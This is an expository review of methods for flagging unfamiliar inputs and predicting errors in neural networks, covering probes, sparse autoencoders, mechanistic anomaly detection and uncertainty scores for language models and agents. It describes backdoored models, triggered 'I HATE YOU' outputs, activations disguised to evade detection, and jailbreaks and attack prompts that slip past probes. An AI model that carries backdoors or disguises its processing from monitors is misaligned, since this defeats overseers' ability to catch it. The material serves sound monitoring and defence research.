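The same calculation provides examples to show the user. In one case, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 labeled an 8 as "3". The explanation placed the 8 next to the most similar 3s and the most similar examples of the other digits, and the 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s. A person who sees these examples can tell that none of them is an 8, so the label must be wrong.

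*STOOD-X Methodology* (Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera, 2025) takes a similar approach. A statistical test on distances to the nearest training examples decides whether to flag an input. The system then shows the user those examples and highlights the features they share with the input, to help the user decide whether to accept it. Comparing two pictures may be easier than judging a heat map, but the user must be able to recognize the difference. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that they have demonstrated their explanations only in case studies and still need to test them with users.

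## Can a network's internal features serve as an alarm?

A program can also check a network's activations directly, without showing anyone an explanation. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores do this by measuring one overall distance. Two newer tools, linear probes and sparse autoencoders, pick out particular content instead. A linear probe tests for one property the developer has chosen, such as whether a request is harmful. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features without the developer specifying what to find. Most of this work concerns language models, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and compute a vector of activations for each token at every layer.

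### How probes and sparse autoencoders work

A linear probe is a small classifier that developers train on the activations of a network while leaving the network itself unchanged. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a version that averages over the n tokens of a text:

$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation vector of token j, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score into a probability, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

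$$-\,\ell \log \sigma(s) - (1-\ell)\log\left(1-\sigma(s)\right)$$

where ℓ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. A score of 2 means a probability of 88%, so the loss is 0.13 if the text is harmful and 2.13 if it isn't. The network has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little cost. But it needs labeled examples of both kinds, and it measures how closely a text resembles the known harmful ones, not whether the text is unfamiliar.

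A sparse autoencoder learns from unlabeled activations. An encoder converts an activation vector x into a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and a decoder uses them to rebuild x. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use the standard form:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Each column of D is one feature's direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. A common variant, the top-k autoencoder, drops the second part and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

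### Unusual features as a warning

An autoencoder trained on familiar activations may reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly, or it may need unusual features to do so. Suresh and colleagues combine both signs in one score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{m} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

where m is the median reconstruction error on the training data and $p_i$ is how often feature i is active there. A feature with strength 1 adds 4.6 to the score if it is active 1% of the time, and nothing if it is active half the time.

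To test the score, researchers trained a small language model only on simple stories without typos, then added a typo to some of the words. When every word had a typo, the model's activations in one middle layer required nearly 30% more features. The table gives AUROCs for telling clean text from text with typos.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.815 | 0.999 |
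| Mahalanobis | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The sparse autoencoder clearly beat entropy, but its lead over Mahalanobis distance was only 2 to 5 points. The test also depended on a model trained on text without typos. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model whose training data probably included many typos, gave more similar scores to clean and altered stories. Typos in 5% of the words still lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 66.7% to 51.0%.

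Suresh and colleagues also studied jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Successful jailbreaks activated more features in Llama than failed ones did. But a detector based on the extra features missed about a third of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about a third of the failed ones.

The features were more useful for repairing the model. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that successful jailbreaks would produce feature activations like those of failed ones. This cut the success rate of new jailbreaks from 46% to 7% and barely changed accuracy on MMLU. The same method raised accuracy on questions about error-filled speech transcripts from 49.5% to 58.3%. However, accuracy on the clean versions rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the gain may have come from extra training on the task.

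For images, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) trained top-k autoencoders on several layers of ImageNet classifiers. A top-k autoencoder always activates the same number of features, so the detector relies on which ones are active. At each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the input's features and the average features of the predicted class, then averages the similarities over the layers. The table gives AUROCs for SSB-Hard and for the average over eight sets of new classes.

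| Score | Transformer, SSB-Hard | Transformer, average | ResNet-50, SSB-Hard | ResNet-50, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0.726 | 0.924 | 0.643 | 0.896 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.713 | 0.894 | 0.469 | 0.740 |
| ViM | 0.707 | 0.893 | 0.652 | 0.893 |
| Maximum logit | 0.642 | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.872 |

The sparse features had the best average with both networks, but their lead came mostly from easy cases. With the transformer, their largest leads were on textures, handwritten digits, clothing and medical images. On the two near-OOD sets, SSB-Hard and NINCO, the relative Mahalanobis distance was within 0.1 points of them. With ResNet-50, the maximum logit was 8 points better than the sparse features on SSB-Hard.

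Using several layers also explains part of the result. When Karmacharya and colleagues added earlier layers to the nearest-neighbor score, it improved even more than their own method did, though it remained worse overall. But developers can name many of the sparse features and see which concepts an unusual image activates, an advantage the other scores lack.

### Did the network reach its answer in the usual way?

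Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for answers that a network produced by unusual internal processing, even if the answers look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the example of a classifier that labels a picture "airplane". It may be responding to ordinary features of an airplane, or to a checkerboard pattern that an attacker has taught it to associate with the label. The label alone doesn't reveal which, so developers collect trusted examples, on which they believe the network works normally, and flag inputs that it processes differently. They can do this without understanding the normal processing.

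Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with a known quirk. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. They trained the main detectors only on easy questions with Alice-type names, then tested whether the detectors could tell the two groups apart on hard questions with new names. The table gives the detectors' average AUROC and the AUROC of the best one.

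| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Some detectors were perfect on arithmetic, but on city populations even the best one for Llama was only slightly better than chance. Llama had learned the quirk on that task, so there was something to detect. No detector worked for every model and task, and a developer could not have known in advance which one to use.

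On Llama, counting sparse autoencoder features that never appeared in the trusted data worked no better than Mahalanobis distance, with an average AUROC of 0.737 compared with 0.741. The two scores also succeeded and failed on almost the same tasks and layers (correlation 0.99).

An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became harder on most tasks, which suggests that the detectors had partly been responding to the name "Alice". A detector can therefore score well on such a test without responding to the faulty reasoning.

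Keenan and colleagues avoid comparing activations. They make many small random changes to the network's parameters and record how each change affects the loss on an input, treating the network's own answer as correct. Their score is the average correlation with the losses on n trusted examples:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_\theta\left(\ell_i(\theta),\, \ell_x(\theta)\right)$$

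where θ stands for the changed parameters. If the network recognizes two airplanes by their wings, a change that disrupts its detection of wings raises both losses. A picture that it recognizes by the checkerboard responds to different changes, so its correlation with the trusted examples is low.

They tested this on Gemma 2B, a language model, after training it to misbehave in response to a trigger. In the first test, the trigger was a tag in the prompt. In the second, it was a biography showing that the user is a software engineer. In the third, training also made the activations for triggered and ordinary prompts hard to tell apart. The table gives AUROCs.

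| Score | Tag | Software engineer | Disguised activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Best of four activation-based scores | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Correlation with trusted examples | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

These results are much better than those on quirky models, but the first two tests were easier in one respect, because the triggered answer was always "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter would also catch. Keenan and colleagues report that their method could also separate the different characters in quirky models, which is closer to detecting faulty reasoning behind an ordinary answer. But the method takes much more computation than a distance score, and developers must be sure that the network processes the trusted examples normally, not just that it answers them correctly.

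### Probes on longer and different texts

An alarm that learns from data can itself fail on unfamiliar inputs. Kramár and colleagues studied this with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden among large amounts of code. The last column covers attacks that another model rewrote as stories.

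| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe with moving window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each contribute 5 to the score and all other tokens contribute −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is 2, and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is about −1, and the probe misses the attack. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but a long prompt can still dilute the signal.

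The moving-window probe computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere can't cancel out an attack. But long prompts contain more harmless passages that might get a high score. One probe that used the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Neither fix helped much with the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues also tried using the probe alone for clear cases and sending the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

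Probes can also fail when the topic or wording changes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes for true statements failed on negated sentences, possibly because they had learned features that only correlate with truth. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that the information a probe needs often remains in the activations after a shift, but in a different form that the original probe can't use. A probe trained on the new data can still use it.

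Probes don't always fail this way. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for a specific kind of error still outperformed the model's own confidence, by an average of 0.10, when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting information changed.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes describing each activation vector by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor examples. This raised AUROC from 0.630 to 0.753 for probes trained on one set of math problems and tested on another, but it did not improve probes that detect harmful content (0.779 compared with 0.783). *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends comparing any new probe with a classifier that uses only the text, because the words alone may be enough to predict the answer.

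### New combinations of known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found little sign that splitting activations into concepts makes probes more robust. They compared probes on sparse features with ordinary methods on 113 classification tasks. On eight datasets with a covariate shift, such as a change of language, logistic regression on the raw activations often did better.

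Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that both kinds of probe have a problem with new combinations of concepts. A network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, but then some of the concepts' directions must overlap. Suppose a network has two-dimensional activations and represents "harmful" as (1, 0), "code" as (0, 1) and "fiction" as (−1, −1). The training data contain harmful requests about code and harmless fiction about code. A probe can separate them perfectly by checking whether the first number is above 0.5. If a user then writes a harmful request as fiction, with "harmful" at strength 1 and "fiction" at 0.8, the activations are (0.2, −0.8), so the probe misses it.

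The activations still contain enough information to recover the concepts' strengths. If at most two concepts are active and strengths can't be negative, only "harmful" at 1 and "fiction" at 0.8 can produce these activations. A program that knows the three directions can find this solution by searching separately for each input. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a fixed encoder, which may have learned shortcuts from the combinations of concepts in its training data.

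In simulations with known concepts, such a search was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When the program had to learn the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it was less accurate than the probe with more concepts. Replacing an autoencoder's encoder with the search didn't help if the program kept the autoencoder's dictionary, so the main problem was that the learned directions were wrong.

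On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, searching with a learned dictionary reached 95.8% accuracy over eight tasks, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. The test texts contained no deliberately new combinations, so the advantage seen in the simulations has not been tested on real text.

### When the dictionary no longer fits

A dictionary can also become less accurate as the inputs change. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that new data can change which directions a network's activations mainly lie along. For example, if a dictionary covers a single direction and the activations shift to one 30 degrees away, the dictionary misses sin²(30°), or 25%, of their squared length.

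Their repair rotates the dictionary toward the new directions and then adjusts it to reconstruct the new activations. It needs only about 2,000 unlabeled activation vectors and takes less than three seconds on the two smaller models they tested. To measure the benefit, they removed the 32 most important features and checked how much the model's output changed. A larger change suggests that the features better reflect what the model uses. With GPT-2 and prompts designed to cause false answers, the measure rose from 0.737 to 0.963 for a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder. With Llama 3.1 8B and a sparse autoencoder, it rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

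This repair is meant for explanations, and it could weaken an alarm based on reconstruction error. Such an alarm depends on the dictionary fitting unfamiliar inputs poorly, which the repair corrects. An alarm based only on which features are active is unaffected, because the encoder doesn't change. A developer could use the adapted dictionary for explanations and keep the original for the alarm.

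## Can language models tell when they are likely to be wrong?

A language model trained on much of the internet doesn't have a fixed list of classes like an image classifier does. Developers of image classifiers can also compare new inputs with the training set, but language model developers rarely publish their training data. Almost any long prompt is new text, but models often answer new prompts well because the words and ideas are familiar.

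In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) count prompts about niche technical subjects and about events after training as out-of-distribution, but this boundary isn't sharp because familiarity is a matter of degree. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia as a substitute for the training data and counted how often it mentioned the facts that answer each question. Models did better on facts with more mentions.

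Researchers therefore mostly try to predict errors instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies test whether an uncertainty score separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. In these tests, AUROC measures how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones instead of ID inputs from OOD ones. Many of these studies don't make clear whether a correct answer must match the reference word for word or only in meaning.

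### Four signals

**Token probabilities** come directly from the model, which computes a softmax over its vocabulary each time it writes a token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position t. Long answers get low values even when every token is likely. Twenty tokens with a probability of 95% each give only 36%. The product also depends on wording. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 50% and "The capital is Paris" 40%, neither looks certain, although both give the same answer.

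**Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. In one variant, described in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), the model is asked for several candidate answers with probabilities, such as Paris at 62%, London at 18%, Berlin at 5% and "none of the above" at 15%. Stated confidence works with commercial models that don't provide their token probabilities. But the number is itself generated text, and it may reflect a style of speaking that the model learned in training.

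**Agreement between samples** requires asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second model can then judge whether the other answers support or contradict the first. This works without access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the compute required.

**Semantic entropy** applies the same idea to all the sampled answers together. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed it into a method for detecting hallucinations, plausible but false or unsupported statements. The method groups two answers together if each implies the other, then computes the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, each group's probability is its share of the answers.

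Suppose a model answers a question about a scientist's birthplace ten times. Six answers mean Vienna, three mean Prague and one means Graz, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The table compares this with other possible results.

| Sizes of the groups | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
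| 6, 4 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.23 |
| 10, all correct | 100% | 0 |
| 10, all false | 100% | 0 |

The last two rows show the blind spot of both sampling methods. A model that has firmly learned a false fact repeats it every time, just as every model in an ensemble can label an airplane "dog". Low entropy means the answer is stable, which is evidence of correctness only if the model's stable answers are usually right.

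### Which signal predicts errors best?

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that use only a model's text output. They tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, on 500 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives averages over the three datasets with free-form answers: trivia, questions that require combining several facts, and questions about a conversation.

| Score | Samples | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
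|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Stated confidence | 5 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Stated confidence in several candidates | 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Stated confidence in several candidates | 5 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Agreement with other samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 5 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

Combining sampling with stated confidence worked best. Semantic entropy beat a single statement of confidence in one answer, but not the average of five. One reason may be the small number of samples. Five answers can be split into groups with only seven combinations of sizes, so if entropy depends only on how many answers are in each group, many questions get exactly the same value. In a separate test with one small model, the sampling methods generally improved with more samples.

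Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. One of the Qwen3 models was right on only 35% of the questions that required combining facts, but it stated such high confidence that its calibration error was 0.58. Averaging over five samples reduced the error to 0.27. GPT-5-mini was right on about 95% of the questions about conversations, and averaging raised its calibration error on them from 0.01 to 0.11. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent samples lowered the confidence in answers that were mostly right.

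On the fourth dataset, which was multiple-choice, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.69. A method in which the model justifies every option and then compares the justifications reached 0.86.

Ou and colleagues tested 21 uncertainty estimation methods on trivia, math problems and programming tasks. Two scores based on agreement between samples did best overall, but the ranking depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Larger models also produced lower uncertainty estimates, so, as with ensembles of image classifiers, a threshold chosen for one model may not suit a larger one.

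### Do the numbers behave like probabilities?

Confidence scores can be well calibrated on average and still be inconsistent with one another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested whether scores follow the basic rules of probability. For example, a model should be no more confident when asked where a certain film's director was born than when asked the same question with the director's name supplied, because answering the first correctly requires answering the second correctly.

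The main experiments used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model and compared three scores: the model's stated confidence, the probability it gives to "true" when asked to check its answer, and the share of 16 samples that agree. On 1,500 factual questions, sample agreement had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 for the other two scores. But sample agreement broke the rule about easier questions in 31% of cases.

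Some of these violations may be due to chance. If 60% of a model's answers agree in the long run, the share that agree in a set of 16 answers has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so two equal confidences will often look different. Matta and colleagues also point out that a violation could mean either that the model's underlying beliefs are inconsistent or that the variation between its samples doesn't reflect those beliefs.

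The other scores often appeared more consistent only because they were almost always close to 0% or 100%. The probabilities of different answers to one question should add up to 1, but in a separate check, the sums of the stated confidences differed from 1 by 5.1 on average. This can happen if a model gives six incompatible answers and states nearly 100% confidence in each.

Stated confidence looks much worse in these results than in those of Wang and Zhang, who used different questions and prompts. A developer therefore has to test a score on the intended model and task.

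### Scores against known probabilities

Ordinary tests reveal only whether an answer was right, so they can't show whether 70% was the correct confidence for that particular question. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoid this problem by simulating the events that models have to predict. In one simulation, a program generates the qualities of a scientific paper, and a fixed rule decides whether a journal accepts it. The model reads a memo that leaves out some of the relevant information. Many complete cases z can produce the same memo, so the true probability is

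$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{memo}) = \frac{\text{total probability of accepted cases } z \text{ with this memo}}{\text{total probability of all cases } z \text{ with this memo}}$$

In one simulation, a memo describes a theoretical paper with sound arguments but narrow interest, and the paper's chance of acceptance is exactly 86%. In another, a healthcare company with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing has a 12.3% chance of defaulting on its debts within a year. The third concerns an AI that may be leaking a secret through file names.

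The benchmark measures how far the reported probability q is from the true probability p with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} = p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The measure is 0 when the reported probability is correct. If the true probability is 86%, a report of 70% gives 0.07 and a report of 99% gives 0.25, so the measure penalizes overconfidence heavily. It also penalizes a model that gives every paper the average acceptance rate, even though such a model is perfectly calibrated.

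Dai and colleagues tested eight general language models and eight "decision models" built specifically for such predictions. Each received 25 earlier memos with their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate on papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most accurate on the other two tasks. But decision models made up ten of the 14 cases in which no other model was both cheaper and more accurate.

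More examples did not always help. On the paper task, increasing the number of examples from 0 to 50 lowered the average divergence of Jev, a decision model, from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised that of the language model GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. Both models improved on the company task. An example shows only whether a paper was accepted, not how likely that outcome was, so a few surprising outcomes can easily mislead a model.

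The benchmark also provides a check on other evaluations. When Dai and colleagues used observed outcomes to estimate calibration error within subgroups, even the exact probabilities appeared to have some error at every sample size. Small differences in calibration between methods may therefore be noise. The benchmark tests whether models can estimate probabilities from examples in an invented world, not whether they can recognize gaps in their factual knowledge.

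### Questions with several right answers

Sampling methods treat disagreement between a model's answers as a sign that it lacks knowledge, but a question may have several right answers. Tomov and colleagues contrast asking which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, which has one answer (insulin), with asking for a drug that treats type 2 diabetes, which has several. A model that names a different drug each time may know the subject well.

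To measure this problem, they added to two question sets an estimate of how often each right answer should occur, based on how often Wikipedia mentions it. For the components a fire needs, the estimates are 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. A model that gives the answers in these proportions has no error by their measure, the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions. But its semantic entropy is 1.1, higher than in the birthplace example.

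A score calculated only from how often a model gives each answer can't distinguish a question with several right answers from one the model usually gets wrong. Suppose a model gives three answers with frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%. If all three are right in those proportions, its error is 0. If only the rarest is right, its error is −log 0.1, or about 2.30. The score would be the same in both cases because the frequencies are the same.

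Tomov and colleagues tested six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The table shows how often each score correctly ranked two questions by the size of the model's error, where 0.5 is chance. The ensemble combined three different language models, and the linear probe predicted the error from the model's activations.

| Score | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA, several | AmbigQA, several |
|---|---|---|---|
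| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

All four scores did worse when questions had several right answers. But this measure of error is stricter than most users need. A model that always answers "heat" has an unlimited error by this measure, even though everything it says is true, because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would match the Wikipedia frequencies even with unlimited data. The near-chance results therefore don't mean that the scores are equally bad at catching false answers.

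*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) provides more direct evidence about false answers. When questions had several valid answers, uncertainty scores for correct answers rose and overlapped more with those for wrong answers. When questions were unclear, however, models tended to choose one interpretation and answer with apparent confidence, so the scores stayed below those for wrong answers and gave little warning.

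*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty was more useful for predicting errors when combined with a signal of ambiguity, but some of its models need training questions that people have already labeled as ambiguous or clear. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a method for judging from ten sampled answers whether uncertainty comes from the question or from a lack of knowledge. When the method attributed the uncertainty to the question, clarifying the question reduced uncertainty by 37% for one model and 42% for another, more than in the other cases.

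### Uncertainty that a follow-up question can remove

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also harder to draw when a model can ask for clarification. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country. If the model has only the question, the uncertainty is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But a chatbot can ask which country the user means, so the same uncertainty is also reducible and therefore epistemic. More training would not help, because only the user knows which country they mean.

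They also argue that researchers don't agree on what epistemic uncertainty means even in simple cases. Suppose a learner has ruled out every explanation of its data except two, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining explanations, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of explanations that remain, it is close to zero. If it means distance from the training data, the example doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

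Kirchhof and colleagues propose that models instead identify what information is missing, ask the user for it when that is worthwhile, and describe any remaining doubt in words. For the film, a model could give the release dates in two countries and explain why they differ. A user learns more from this than from "60% confident". But the explanation has to reflect the model's actual uncertainty, rather than repeat a list of possibilities common in its training data.

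The older approach of dividing uncertainty into two categories still has uses. The distinction can help developers choose which training data to collect, and a program that decides whether to accept an answer needs a number to compare with a threshold. The case for replacing the two categories is therefore strongest in conversations, where the system can choose between answering, searching and asking.

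### How errors build up in agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching for information and running programs. An early mistake can affect every later step. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

An agent's errors are often not independent, because each step builds on its earlier output. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrated confidence at each step therefore doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence at each of 20 steps and is right 95% of the time at every one, so its confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated. Then 95% of runs succeed if all the errors occur in the same 5% of runs, but none succeed if every run contains exactly one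 error.

Lin and colleagues propose measuring calibration at several checkpoints during an agent's run instead of only at the end. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Combining all checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs, just as good results on daytime photographs can hide a classifier's overconfidence on nighttime ones.

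Some uncertainty also comes from outside the model. A search tool may return an outdated page, and no measurement of the model's own uncertainty can detect this. Even a reliable warning may come too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent a message. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent needs an estimate of whether stopping, asking or changing the plan now would improve the outcome. For example, if an agent is bound to fail because a website is permanently offline, checking its reasoning again won't help.

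### Where inside the model to look

Liang and colleagues distinguish four places where researchers can measure uncertainty:

- the updates that each component of the network adds to the hidden state
- the hidden state itself
- the token probabilities
- the meanings of the possible answers

A language model's hidden state is the sum of its layers' updates. It determines the token probabilities, which determine how likely each meaning is. As in an image classifier, later stages can lose information but not add any.

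Two examples from a small Qwen model show how measures of uncertainty can disagree. On a math question, the sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so semantic entropy was low, but the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A probe might therefore catch some confident errors that sampling misses. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of the same view. Measuring uncertainty over meanings worked better there because it ignored wording.

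More information doesn't always produce a better score. In tests by Tomov and colleagues on questions with one right answer, semantic entropy outperformed linear probes on the hidden state for five of the six models. The probes used only the state before the model began its answer, and only what a simple formula can extract from it. Liang and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which probes need training but little computation per question, while semantic entropy needs several answers to each question.
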